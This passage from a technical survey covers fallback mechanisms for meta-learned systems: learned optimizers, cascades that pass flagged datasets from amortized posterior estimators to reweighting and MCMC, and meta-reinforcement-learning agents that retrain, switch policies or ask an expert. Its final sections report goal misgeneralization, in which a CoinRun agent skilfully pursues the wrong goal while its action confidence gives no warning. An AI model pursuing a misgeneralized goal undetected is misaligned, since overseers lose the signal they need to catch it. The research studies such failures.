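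Much of this stability comes from restricting what the network controls. Celo2 rescales each update to a standard size and leaves the step size to the user, so a strange output can point in a bad direction but cannot produce an enormous step. On a small language model, rescaling reduced the validation loss from 3.96 to 3.81. The user has to tune the step size for each task, and the researchers tried seven values for most tasks. Part of the adaptation to an unfamiliar task therefore comes from this search, not from the learned rule.

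Huang and colleagues address late failures in meta-training. Their method, ELO, saves the state at which a practice run reached its lowest loss, just before it stalled or diverged, and starts many later runs from there. These harder runs made meta-training unstable, so ELO also blends in the updates of a standard optimizer, whose share falls from 100% to zero during meta-training. ELO raised the ImageNet accuracy of a vision transformer trained with an older learned optimizer from 32.1% to 75.2%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. Celo2 trained with ELO reached 76.4%. It also beat AdamW and Muon, another standard optimizer, on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters, but Muon was better at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong standard ones.

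*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) reports worse results for Celo2. It compares four learned optimizers with Adam at its default settings on 12 unfamiliar tasks. On average, the paper's own optimizer was 5.3% better than Adam, VeLO was 4.5% better, μLO was 0.4% better and Celo2 was 6.0% worse. Tuning Adam for each task gained 2.9%, which removes more than half of the best learned optimizer's advantage. The models in these tasks were much smaller than those on which Celo2 did well. Together, the results suggest that success on one group of unfamiliar tasks is weak evidence about another.

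Choi and colleagues also tested their optimizer on BERT-Base, a language model about 10,000 times larger than any network in its meta-training, and report that it matched Adam. But both reached a loss of 7.41, compared with 3.40 and 3.74 on a much smaller version of the model. They may have matched only because neither trained the larger model well.

None of these newer optimizers uses a guard that can switch to a fallback during a task. Instead, they use standard optimizers in fixed roles. Celo2 uses AdamW for one-dimensional parameters, such as biases, and ELO uses a standard optimizer only in meta-training. Choi and colleagues use Adam for the input embeddings and output layer of language models, which reduced the small BERT model's loss from 3.76 to 3.46.

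The extra gradient computation is probably one reason. On ImageNet, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps, and a guard that nearly doubled the number of gradients would cancel a gain of that size. Memory is another reason, because a loss guard would have to store the state of both optimizers, which is about five numbers per parameter for Celo2 and three for Adam. A ten-step comparison may also be too short to judge VeLO, which its designers trained to minimize the loss at the end of a run rather than throughout it.

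Switching also requires deciding what to do with an optimizer's memory. Adam and most learned optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, which become misleading if the guard discards the steps that produced them. SGD without momentum has no such memory. *AOS* (2026) switches among three standard optimizers using signals such as gradient noise and curvature. At each switch, it converts these averages from one optimizer's form to the other's. If the step sizes differ greatly, it also phases in the new one over 400 steps. A guard for newer learned optimizers would probably need something similar.

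### Using the learned method as the backup

Kimiaei and Babaie-Kafaki (2026), in *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods*, reverse the usual roles. Their standard algorithm moves in the direction

d = −g + β d_previous,

where g is the gradient and a classical formula sets β. A small network proposes a value of β only when the formula breaks down or progress stalls for a long time. A second network suggests a step size only after the usual search for one has failed. Both networks learn during the run itself, so there is no meta-training distribution, but the program still rejects a prediction if its inputs are too unlike the examples collected so far.

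The program also checks the proposed direction before taking a step. The direction must point sufficiently downhill, with g·d ≤ −δ‖g‖², and must not be too long, with ‖d‖ ≤ κ‖g‖, where δ and κ are constants. Setting β = 0 gives plain steepest descent, which always meets both conditions, so a safe direction is always available. These checks use quantities that the algorithm has already computed and need no trial steps.

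On 480 standard test problems, the networks made all six versions of the algorithm more robust. The learned versions needed roughly as many function and gradient evaluations as the originals, but took longer to run. This matters less when each evaluation takes a long time. On one such problem, estimating the conductivity of a material, the learned versions showed potential to reduce both the number of evaluations and the computing time.

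## Passing flagged tasks to a slower and more reliable method

A guard for an optimizer can monitor the training loss, but a guard for an amortized posterior estimator has no such signal, because nobody knows the true parameters behind a real dataset. Many scientific models have a computable likelihood p(y | θ), so Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can produce a reliable posterior for one dataset at a time. MCMC takes seconds or minutes per dataset, while the estimator takes milliseconds, so a cascade tries the estimator on every dataset and uses MCMC only where faster methods fail.

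*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) tests a cascade of this kind. A distance test determines whether the program accepts the network's posterior draws. If not, the program reweights the draws to correct them, and if that fails too, it runs MCMC.

Before using the network on real data, researchers check it on simulated datasets with known parameters. In simulation-based calibration, the program ranks each true value among the network's posterior draws for that dataset. If the posteriors are correct, every rank is equally likely. A network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would also pass, so they also compare the posterior medians with the true values.

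### The distance test

The test reduces each dataset y to a short list of summary statistics s(y), which come from the summary network or from an expert. It computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the summaries over 10,000 training simulations, and then the Mahalanobis distance of the new dataset:

D(y) = √[ (s(y) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s(y) − μ) ].

The test measures how far a dataset's summaries are from those of the average simulation, in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations between the summaries. It flags the dataset if this distance is greater than that of 95% of the training simulations. It serves the same purpose as the MMD test on summaries but is simpler to calculate.

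Setting the threshold from training data can cause extra false alarms, as the calibration of detectors showed. With 10,000 simulations and at most 16 summaries, estimating μ and Σ barely raises the false-alarm rate, but a summary network overfitted to its training data could still raise it.

### Reweighting the network's draws

For a flagged dataset, the program takes 2,000 draws from the network's posterior q and gives each one an importance weight:

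w = p(y | θ) p(θ) / q(θ | y).

The numerator is proportional to the exact posterior, so draws from regions where the network assigns too little probability get large weights. The weights are all equal if the network is exactly right, but a few draws can dominate the result if it is badly wrong.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) measures this danger by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights, which for 2,000 draws means the top 134. When the distribution's shape parameter k is positive, the probability of a weight above t shrinks roughly like t^(−1/k), so a larger k makes extreme weights more likely. The method then replaces the top weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, which makes the estimates more stable.

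The estimate of k, written k̂, also serves as the check. A rule of thumb for the number of draws needed is 10^(1/(1 − k)), which gives 100 draws for k = 0.5, about 2,150 for k = 0.7, 100,000 for k = 0.8 and 10 billion for k = 0.9. Li and colleagues accept the reweighted draws if k̂ is at most 0.7. Above that value, bias also starts to dominate the error, so the usual estimate of the standard error becomes unreliable.

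Reweighting corrects a posterior that is too wide more easily than one that is too narrow. For example, suppose the exact posterior is an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the network returns an exponential with mean m. If m is below 1, the weights have k = 1 − m, so reweighting can correct a posterior half as wide as it should be (k = 0.5) but not one a quarter as wide (k = 0.75). If m is above 1, the weights are bounded, and reweighting works well unless m is very large. Li and colleagues note that an undertrained network tends to make its posteriors too wide.

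This advantage weakens as the number of parameters grows. Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a distribution with heavier tails than its normal target, so the weights were bounded. In 128 dimensions, only a few draws had weights noticeably above zero, a problem that the k̂ diagnostic detected. The models that Li and colleagues tested have between three and ten parameters, so their success with reweighting may not carry over to much larger models.

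### Running MCMC from the rejected draws

If k̂ is too high, the program runs Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the gradient of the posterior to make long moves. The chains start from the network's rejected draws or the reweighted ones. *Compositional neural networks for multimodal X-ray and neutron scattering inversion* (2026) uses the same idea and notes that such draws already cover several plausible regions, whereas a classical start places all the chains near one best fit.

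The network affects only where the chains start, so its errors disappear once the chains converge. By contrast, *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) builds learned updates into the sampler without correcting them, and acknowledges that longer chains do not remove the resulting bias.

Li and colleagues run 2,048 chains in parallel on a graphics processor. They discard 200 warm-up steps and keep one draw from each chain. The standard convergence check, R̂, asks whether different chains have similar averages, but a single draw is too noisy an average to tell. Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Nested R̂*, solve this by grouping chains that share a starting point into "superchains". If B is the variance between the superchains' averages and W is the variance within superchains, then

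nested R̂ = √(1 + B/W).

Li and colleagues use 16 superchains of 128 chains each. Once the chains no longer depend on their starting points, B is about W/128 and nested R̂ is about 1.004. They accept the draws if nested R̂ is below 1.01, which means B is less than about 2% of W. With ordinary R̂, each chain would need about 50 independent draws to meet the same limit.

In tests on 20 datasets from each problem, starting from rejected draws rather than random points shortened the warm-up for the extreme-value and decision models described below and made little difference for the Bernoulli model. For the mouse data, random starts converged faster at first, but the two methods were about level by step 200.

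Both k̂ and nested R̂ can miss a region that none of the network's draws reached. Suppose the exact posterior has two separate peaks of equal size, and the network matches one perfectly and omits the other. All the observed weights are then equal, so k̂ gives no warning, and chains that start in one peak may agree without finding the other. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy tail can look light in an artificial example, but report seeing this in practice only with very small samples. Training also makes a network less likely to omit a peak, but only on datasets like those it trained on.

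### Results on four problems

In the extreme-value problem, each dataset has 65 observations, such as yearly maxima, and the model has a location, a scale and a shape parameter. Li and colleagues drew 1,000 test datasets from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training. The other problems are a regression with yes-or-no outcomes (the Bernoulli model), modelling how mice respond to visual stimuli of varying strength, and modelling people's reaction times in an online association test. The last column gives the estimated time to run MCMC on every dataset.

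| Problem | Accepted at once | Repaired by reweighting | Settled by MCMC | Unresolved | Minutes | Minutes, MCMC only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 | 85 |
| Bernoulli | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 | 688 |
| Mouse responses | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 | 2,217 |
| Human decisions | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 | 11,594 |

On the extreme-value data, the distance test flagged 477 datasets, and reweighting repaired three quarters of them. MCMC ran on only the remaining 120 but took 11 of the 15 minutes. The 33 datasets that were still unresolved had failed the convergence check. For such cases, Li and colleagues recommend a longer warm-up, another sampler or a revised model, which would add to the 15 minutes.

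The Bernoulli test datasets came from the training prior, so every flag was a false alarm. The test flagged 481 of the 10,000 datasets (4.8%), close to the 5% it was set to allow. This result doesn't rule out extra false alarms from an overfitted summary network, because the Bernoulli model uses a fixed formula for its summaries.

Even among these familiar datasets, 56 of the 481 flagged ones (12%) had a k̂ above 0.7. The distance test is a poor guide to how hard a familiar dataset is for the network, and in this problem datasets further from the average had slightly better posteriors. If the accepted datasets had also been checked and had failed at the same rate, about 1,100 of them would have gone to MCMC as well. Failing the check would not make their draws useless, since the rejected Bernoulli draws were of good quality.

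In real data, the test flagged 15% of the 8,526 mouse datasets and 10% of the 15,000 human datasets, compared with the 5% expected without any shift. Reweighting was enough for 93% of the flagged mouse datasets but only 55% of the flagged human ones. Running MCMC on the remaining flagged human datasets took 526 of the 659 total minutes.

### How accurate the accepted draws are

Li and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing their results on up to 100 datasets from each group with carefully tuned MCMC runs. One of their measures is the average share of each parameter's posterior that does not overlap with the MCMC posterior. Their rule of thumb is that a value below 0.2 is good.

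Except in the Bernoulli problem, the draws that the distance test rejected were much worse than those it accepted. Reweighted draws were almost as accurate as MCMC draws. The accepted network draws were good for most datasets but less accurate than both, so the datasets that look most ordinary get the least accurate posteriors. The test also accepted poor posteriors for some datasets close to the training average. Raising the share of training simulations above the threshold from 1% to 50% barely changed the typical quality of the accepted draws, so a stricter threshold is an inefficient way to find these failures.

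Li and colleagues suggest reweighting every dataset when accuracy matters most. At the measured speeds, reweighting the accepted datasets would add less than a minute for the extreme-value problem but about seven hours for the human decisions, not counting any extra MCMC. Another check for individual datasets trains a classifier to tell the network's posterior draws from true parameters, but its reliability depends heavily on how well the classifier is trained.

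### When a cascade saves time

Let T be the training time, N the number of datasets, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ the time per dataset for the network, reweighting and MCMC. If the distance test flags a share f₁ of datasets and reweighting fails on a share f₂ of those, the average time per dataset is

T/N + c₁ + f₁c₂ + f₁f₂c₃.

For the extreme-value data, T is 180 seconds, c₁ is 0.006, c₂ is 0.1 and c₃ is 5.5. With f₁ = 0.477 and f₂ = 0.252, the four terms are 0.18, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.66 seconds. They add up to 0.9 seconds, compared with 5.1 for MCMC alone.

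The same calculation gives the number of datasets at which the cascade has saved as much time as training took, and the speedup it would approach as the number of datasets grows.

| Problem | Share reaching MCMC | Datasets needed to break even | Speedup with very many datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 12% | about 41 | about 7 |
| Bernoulli | 0.6% | about 12 | about 150 |
| Mouse responses | 1.1% | about 23 | about 70 |
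| Human decisions | 4.5% | about 116 | about 20 |

The speedup depends largely on the share of datasets that reach MCMC. Even if the network and reweighting took no time, the speedup could not exceed roughly 1/(f₁f₂), which is 8 for the extreme-value data. Making the network fail less often would therefore help much more than making it faster.

Reweighting saves time if the share of flagged datasets it repairs exceeds c₂/c₃, the ratio of its time per dataset to that of MCMC. This ratio was between 1% and 4% in all four problems, and reweighting repaired at least 55% of the flagged datasets. For 1,000 extreme-value datasets, the full cascade would take less time than MCMC alone as long as fewer than about 88% of them reached MCMC. For 100 datasets, the limit would be about 58%, because the training time would be spread over fewer datasets.

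Training can also take longer than the MCMC it replaces. In *From Mice to Trains* (2026), which applies amortized inference to graphs, training took about 39 minutes and MCMC on all 500 test graphs took 33. At that rate, the network would save time only beyond about 590 graphs, even if it never needed a fallback. These figures exclude failed training attempts and the time a person spends on unresolved datasets.

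Reported speedups also vary between versions of the same test. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow (Extended Abstract)* (Schmitt, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 90 times faster inference on an extreme-value task with 1,000 datasets, whereas the times in the later paper imply a speedup of just under six times.

### Models without a computable likelihood

Both reweighting and MCMC need to evaluate p(y | θ). Many researchers use amortized inference because their simulator can generate data but cannot compute this probability. For them, the cascade ends at the distance test, so they can reject a posterior but have no better one to replace it with.

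*BayesFlow 2* describes how a second network can learn to approximate the likelihood, which MCMC can then use. But the chains would converge to a posterior that includes the second network's errors, and nested R̂ would not detect them. The second network could also be least accurate on the flagged datasets, since it learns from the same simulations as the first.

### Network error and model error

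A posterior can be wrong because the network fails on a dataset or because the model doesn't describe that dataset. MCMC corrects only the network's error. It still returns the assumed model's posterior, as in the sine-curve example.

The linear example separates the two errors. With two labels from the slope of −1, the exact posterior mean was −0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Suppose a network that was not trained on such data returns a mean of 0.4 with the same standard deviation. Its draws lie about 26 standard deviations from the exact posterior, so reweighting fails and the cascade runs MCMC, which returns −0.67 and removes the network's error of 1.07. The remaining error of 0.33 comes from the prior and the small number of labels, so more computation on these two labels will not remove it.

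The extreme-value test has the same problem. The training prior limits the shape parameter to between −0.6 and 0.6, but about 13% of draws from the wider test prior fall outside that range. The reweighting and MCMC formulas both use the training prior, so the cascade can never return the true value for these datasets. It may still accept their posteriors, and the accuracy comparison wouldn't count this as an error if the reference runs used the training prior too.

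Only the distance test in the cascade can respond to model error, and it doesn't show whether an unusual dataset will cause problems for the network, the model or both. It can also miss model error, as the MMD test did with the wrong variance in the Gaussian problem with two summaries. Reweighting and MCMC would not help there, because they would only confirm that the network matched the posterior under the assumed model.

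A designer can get a measure of model error from the reweighting step with almost no extra computation. The average of the unnormalized weights estimates p(y), which the likelihood score uses as evidence of misfit. Li and colleagues' algorithm loses this average when it rescales the weights to sum to one. Keeping it would let the program compare each dataset with simulated ones even after correcting the dataset's posterior. The estimate is unreliable when k̂ is high. In that case, the designer can simulate new data from the MCMC posterior and check whether they resemble the real data.

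The two errors also need different remedies. For network error, a designer can train longer or use a larger network. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) offers a diagnostic that shows whether the summary network lost information or the inference network didn't use it. For model error, the designer has to change the model. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) adds an explicit model of the difference between simulations and reality and fits it to real observations. This doesn't require the observations' true parameters, but the designer must still choose what kinds of error the added model can represent.

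## Retraining, switching policy or asking for help in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent, unlike a posterior estimator, gathers its own data, and *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that these data depend on what the agent has learned. Meta-training teaches the agent where to explore. If it explores only where training tasks had their rewards, it may never collect the data that would show that a task is new.

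Suppose that in training the goal was always at one of ten equally likely spots on the left of a room, and the agent learned a path past three of them. In a new task the goal is on the right, so the agent walks its path and finds nothing. Under the learned prior, finding nothing has probability 0.7, which gives a likelihood score of only 0.36. Walking the same path again adds no evidence. Even if the agent checked nine spots and found nothing, the probability would be 0.1, so a detector with a 5% threshold would not flag the task until the agent had checked all ten.

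Trials can also be harmful or impossible to undo, as when a robot falls. The fallbacks for agents differ mainly in how many trials they need on the new task.

### Consistency in theory and in practice

A consistent learner reaches the right answer on any task, given enough data. Researchers usually apply the term to meta-learners that adapt by gradient descent, such as MAML. In *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) follow this convention but note that deep reinforcement learning rarely satisfies the theory's assumptions. They therefore test whether the label predicts what happens with a large but limited amount of data.

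Xiong and colleagues compared MAML with two learners that keep their weights fixed after meta-training. RL² is a recurrent network that stores what it has learned about a task in its hidden state. VariBAD trains an encoder to predict how the environment behaves and passes the encoder's belief about the task to a separate policy. Neither is consistent because, however long the agent acts, the network may be unable to represent a new task, or the policy may respond wrongly to an unfamiliar representation. They also tested versions of both that keep updating all their weights by gradient training on the new task.

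Their consistency score compares the adapted agent with one trained on the new task from scratch:

score = (R_adapted − R_untrained) / (R_scratch − R_untrained),

where R is the agent's return. A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as one trained from scratch, and 0 means that it did no better than an untrained network. The consistency rate is the number of steps that training from scratch takes to reach its peak, divided by the number that the meta-trained agent takes. A rate above 1 means that meta-training saved time.

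In the navigation tasks, the agent starts at the center of a circle of radius 1 and must find a goal on its edge. Meta-training used goals in one quarter of the circle, and testing used goals in another. The reward is the negative distance to the goal, but in the sparse version it is zero unless the agent is close. In the locomotion tasks, a simulated cheetah trained on one range of speeds and was tested on another, or had to run as far as possible in a given direction. The hardest test transferred agents between the cheetah and a four-legged "ant". The table gives the average scores on OOD tasks.

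| Learner | Navigation | Sparse navigation | Cheetah speed | Cheetah speed to direction | Between cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², retrained | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, retrained | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

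The scores are negative because an agent that confidently walks to the wrong side can end at a distance of 2 from the goal, while one that barely moves stays at about 1 from every goal. Continued training raised VariBAD's navigation score from −0.20 to 0.91, above MAML's 0.80, so a designer doesn't have to choose a consistent method in advance.

The improvement took far more data, though. RL² and VariBAD adapt within a few episodes when their weights are fixed, while retraining on navigation had a budget of 2 million steps, or 20,000 episodes. A high consistency rate also doesn't show that the meta-trained weights were useful, since training from scratch scores 1 by definition. On navigation with the ordinary reward, the retrained versions of RL² and VariBAD scored below 1 on most OOD tasks, so training from scratch with the same budget would have worked better on those tasks.

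On the cheetah, adapting a meta-trained agent was faster than training from scratch roughly when the new speed was closer to the training speed than to zero. Meta-training at 1 to 2 meters per second would therefore save time at 2 to 3, but meta-training to run backwards at 2 to 3 would not.

Xiong and colleagues also continued meta-training on many tasks from the new distribution and tested on other tasks from it. VariBAD scored 0.79 on sparse navigation and RL² scored 0.71. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the budget was four times larger and the baseline was meta-training from scratch.

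Retraining still needs a trigger. Updating the weights on every task would remove that need, but it caused a dip in performance on some familiar tasks. Xiong and colleagues leave automatic detection of out-of-distribution tasks to future work.

### A fallback with nothing to learn from

MAML's score of 0.00 on sparse navigation shows how a consistent method can fail. Policy-gradient training changes the weights in proportion to

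(return − baseline) × ∇ log π(actions),

averaged over episodes, where π is the policy's probability of the actions taken. The agent explored only in the direction of its training goals, so every return was zero. The gradients of all its weights stayed at zero throughout adaptation, and more episodes of the same kind would have changed nothing. MAML's consistency rate was nevertheless very high, because it "converged" at once to a useless policy. The rate is therefore misleading without the score.

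Retrained VariBAD did somewhat better because parts of it can learn without a reward. At first, an agent meta-trained to go left followed a fixed path to the left. Gradient updates then fitted its encoder to the new transitions and changed its value estimates, which disturbed the policy and sent the agent in new directions. It sometimes found the goal on the right this way, but only by chance. Its average score was 0.29.

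This failure limits detection as well as adaptation. An alarm based on rewards would have received only zeros, and switching to gradient descent after an alarm would not have helped MAML. The fallback for such a task needs a different way of exploring, which Xiong and colleagues suggest for further work.

### Adapting a model before the policy

An agent can retrain with less real experience if it can generate some of its training data. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) uses a model that predicts the next state and reward. Training this model is ordinary supervised learning, so gradient descent can adapt it from a small set of recorded steps, whereas adapting a policy by gradient descent usually takes many new episodes.

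Their method, MIER, meta-trains a model p̂(s′, r | s, a; θ, φ), which predicts the next state s′ and reward r from the current state s and action a. The weights θ are shared, and the short vector φ describes the task. On a new task, MIER proceeds as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred steps and adjust φ by gradient descent until the model predicts them well.
2. Give the adjusted φ to the policy as an extra input. On a familiar task, the policy already knows how to use it, and adaptation ends here.
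3. On an unfamiliar task, φ may be unlike anything the policy has seen. Take stored states from all the training tasks, let the policy choose an action in each, and use the adapted model to predict the next state and reward.
4. Train the policy on these relabelled steps with a standard algorithm.

Each prediction covers one step from a real state, so errors don't build up as they would over a long imagined episode. MIER also holds back a fifth of the new data and uses the model to relabel experience only if the model's loss on that fifth is below a fixed threshold. This check covers only states the agent visited in the new task, while the relabelled states come from everywhere the agent went in training.

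In one test, the cheetah trained at target speeds of 0 to 1.5 meters per second and then had to run at 2.5 to 3. In another, an ant trained on directions covering three quarters of a circle and then had to move in the remaining quarter. To change the dynamics, Mendonca and colleagues reversed the controls of several joints, always including one that had never been reversed in training. MIER adapted from 200 or 400 steps (one or two episodes). It outperformed the earlier methods on all of these tests, and relabelling worked better than adjusting φ alone. Returns still fell as tasks moved further from the training range.

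The tests used rewards that vary with speed or direction, so almost any movement is informative. In navigation tasks with sparse rewards, the collected steps would all have zero reward, and nothing in them would lead a model fitted to them to predict a goal on the unexplored side.

*RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) runs ordinary reinforcement learning inside the meta-learner instead of after it. While the agent acts, a standard algorithm estimates the value of each action in the current task. RL³ gives these estimates to an RL²-style network, along with the number of times the agent has tried each action. The estimates converge to the correct values on any task if the agent explores enough, so they give the network general guidance that improves with time.

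On randomly generated environments, RL² got worse as the time allowed for each task grew, while RL³ kept improving. On OOD versions of a simple bandit problem the difference was small, with total rewards of 434.9 and 430.2 and a standard error of 2.8 for each. RL³ was clearly better on grid mazes with more obstacles, more danger tiles or goals only in the corners. It roughly doubled the computation on these mazes, but a coarser version added only 10% and kept most of the benefit. All the tests had discrete states. The RL³ network learns during meta-training how much to rely on the value estimates, rather than following a rule for switching to them, and what it learns could fail on an OOD task.

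### Choosing among policies trained for different shifts

An agent can avoid retraining by switching to a policy prepared in advance. Greenberg and colleagues' RoML trains one policy for a chosen level of robustness. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) train several policies, each for a different amount of shift, and choose among them by testing them on the new tasks.

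A small search problem shows why one policy isn't enough. Suppose 20 of 100 possible goals occurred in training, and the agent tries one goal at random in each episode until it finds the right one. The table gives the average number of episodes it needs for different shares of attempts at the other 80 goals.

| Share of attempts on new goals | Familiar goal | New goal | Average if 20% of tasks have new goals |
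|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | never found | unlimited |
| 10% | 22 | 800 | 178 |
| 50% | 40 | 160 | 64 |
| 90% | 200 | 89 | 178 |

An agent that never tries new goals has unlimited loss if even a few tasks contain them, which matches MAML's failure on sparse navigation. But the policy that is best for this shift takes twice as long on familiar tasks. Ajay and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. Preparing for too much shift adds about as much loss as preparing for too little by the same factor, so a set of policies prepared for closely spaced amounts of shift keeps this loss small whatever the true shift.

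DiAMetR learns a generative model of the training tasks and uses it to generate new ones. As in AR-MAML, an adversary makes hard tasks more common while keeping the task distribution within a distance ε of the training distribution. Repeating this with larger values of ε produces the set of policies. In ant navigation, the generated targets spread further outside the training circle as ε grew.

After deployment, DiAMetR treats the choice of policy as a multi-armed bandit problem. It runs one policy on a task for several episodes, records the return and uses Thompson sampling to choose the next. Thompson sampling can do badly with a wrong prior over tasks, but here it only has to compare the returns of a few whole policies. DiAMetR repeats this for 250 trials. Ajay and colleagues let RL², VariBAD and HyperX fine-tune for the same 250 trials, which makes the comparison much fairer than if their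 weights had stayed fixed.

On four simulated problems, DiAMetR matched or outperformed all three on familiar and shifted tasks. Its returns fell as the shift increased, but more slowly than theirs, so its advantage grew. Choosing ε by trial worked better than fixing a middle value in advance, and the most robust policy did poorly when the shift was small.

The method needs no task score because it measures returns directly, but it assumes that the new task distribution stays fixed long enough to try every policy many times. It can't help with the first unfamiliar task, and it is designed to use some of its 250 trials on policies that may turn out to be wrong.

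### Newer methods

More recent work tries to prepare the meta-learned policy for unfamiliar tasks from the start. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (TAVT; Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy on artificial tasks made by mixing the learned codes of real ones. It arranges the codes so that the distance between two of them reflects how much the tasks' rewards and dynamics differ. A mixture can fall outside the range of the original codes, which gives the policy some practice beyond the real training tasks.

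Several older methods were retested on a simulated robot arm that must reach a target or push an object to it. The new goals lay in a gap within the training region in the "between" tests and outside that region in the "beyond" tests. The table gives the success rates.

| Method | Reach, familiar | Reach, between | Reach, beyond | Push, familiar | Push, between | Push, beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
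| MAML | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| RL² | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| VariBAD | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| MIER | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| TAVT | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

MIER's low scores are weak evidence about its fallback, since it did just as badly on familiar tasks. A detector would need to catch drops like those of MAML and RL². Both succeeded on at least 94% of familiar tasks, but in the "beyond" tests MAML's success rate fell to 48% for reaching and 55% for pushing, and RL²'s fell to 73% and 38%. TAVT lost very little. However, every test kept the same kind of task and changed only a goal, a speed or a mass, and most of the new values lay between training values. TAVT can't detect a task that its mixtures don't cover.

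Two methods from 2026 learn only from recorded data. MetaSTAR, from *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trains in a learned model of the environment and keeps its value estimates conservative. The paper reports high returns within the first episode of an OOD task and stable returns over the next four. FLORA, from *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction*, estimates its own uncertainty to detect OOD actions. Such actions do not necessarily indicate an OOD task, because the recorded data for a familiar task can lack some actions.

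*Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to a task detector. Its agents predict which known class of task they are in. On OOD tasks that shared some units with the training tasks, they confidently chose the nearest class, which may help them act well. On tasks with no clear similarity, their predictions were weak. The paper suggests flagging a task when confidence falls below a threshold such as 50%, but this would miss a task that looks familiar and needs different behavior.

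### Asking an expert

An agent can also hand control to a person or a better-trained system. The main experiments on this use agents with one fixed policy rather than meta-learners, but they test the same kinds of alarm.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. In training, the coin is always at the far right of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had shown that agents trained this way learn to run to the right. When the coin is elsewhere, they skilfully reach the end of the level but often miss the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

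Trinh and colleagues let such an agent ask an expert for help at any step. The expert had been trained on levels with randomly placed coins. They tried five signals from the agent's choice of action: the probability and the raw score (logit) of its most likely action, the same two quantities for the action it sampled, and the entropy of all its action probabilities. They also tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar observations close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it. One version of the detector took the screen image as input, and the other took the agent's internal features.

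Every signal did better than never asking for help. The five action signals performed about equally well, and Deep SVDD did better with internal features than with images. But asking at random steps beat all five action signals and roughly matched Deep SVDD.

The reason was timing. With the action signals, the agent asked most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. Random requests were spread over the level, so some came early enough for the expert to lead the agent to the coin. Trinh and colleagues do not report exactly what share of the action-signal requests came late.

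They set each threshold at a percentile of the action signal's values on training levels. A threshold that would trigger requests on 20% of training steps also triggered them on about 20% of steps in the new levels. The signal therefore had nearly the same overall distribution in both, so a detector that monitored only how often the agent was unsure would have found almost no difference.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot manipulation. Each request for help carries a penalty, and the score averages over several penalty sizes. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Methods based on the agent's action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments.

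Choosing a threshold is difficult because the expert and the new tasks are unavailable in training. Danesh and colleagues simulate both by training a deliberately weak agent on a few tasks, then letting it ask the normal agent for help on the full set of training tasks. They keep the threshold that works best. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. The simulation requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks, and the study excluded environments where the researchers couldn't build a suitable weak agent.

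Replacing this simulation with tests on the real new tasks improved the results only slightly in most environments. Replacing the thresholds with a neural network trained on the new tasks to decide when to ask for help improved the results substantially in ten environments. No designer could train that network before deployment, but its results suggest that the main limit is using a single threshold on a single signal.

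### Why a wrong goal gives no warning

An agent's action probabilities reflect uncertainty about how to pursue the goal it has learned, not about the goal itself. For an agent that has learned to run right, a coin in the middle of the level doesn't make running right less attractive. Similarly, the learner with a prior of sine curves showed no uncertainty about whether the task was a sine curve.

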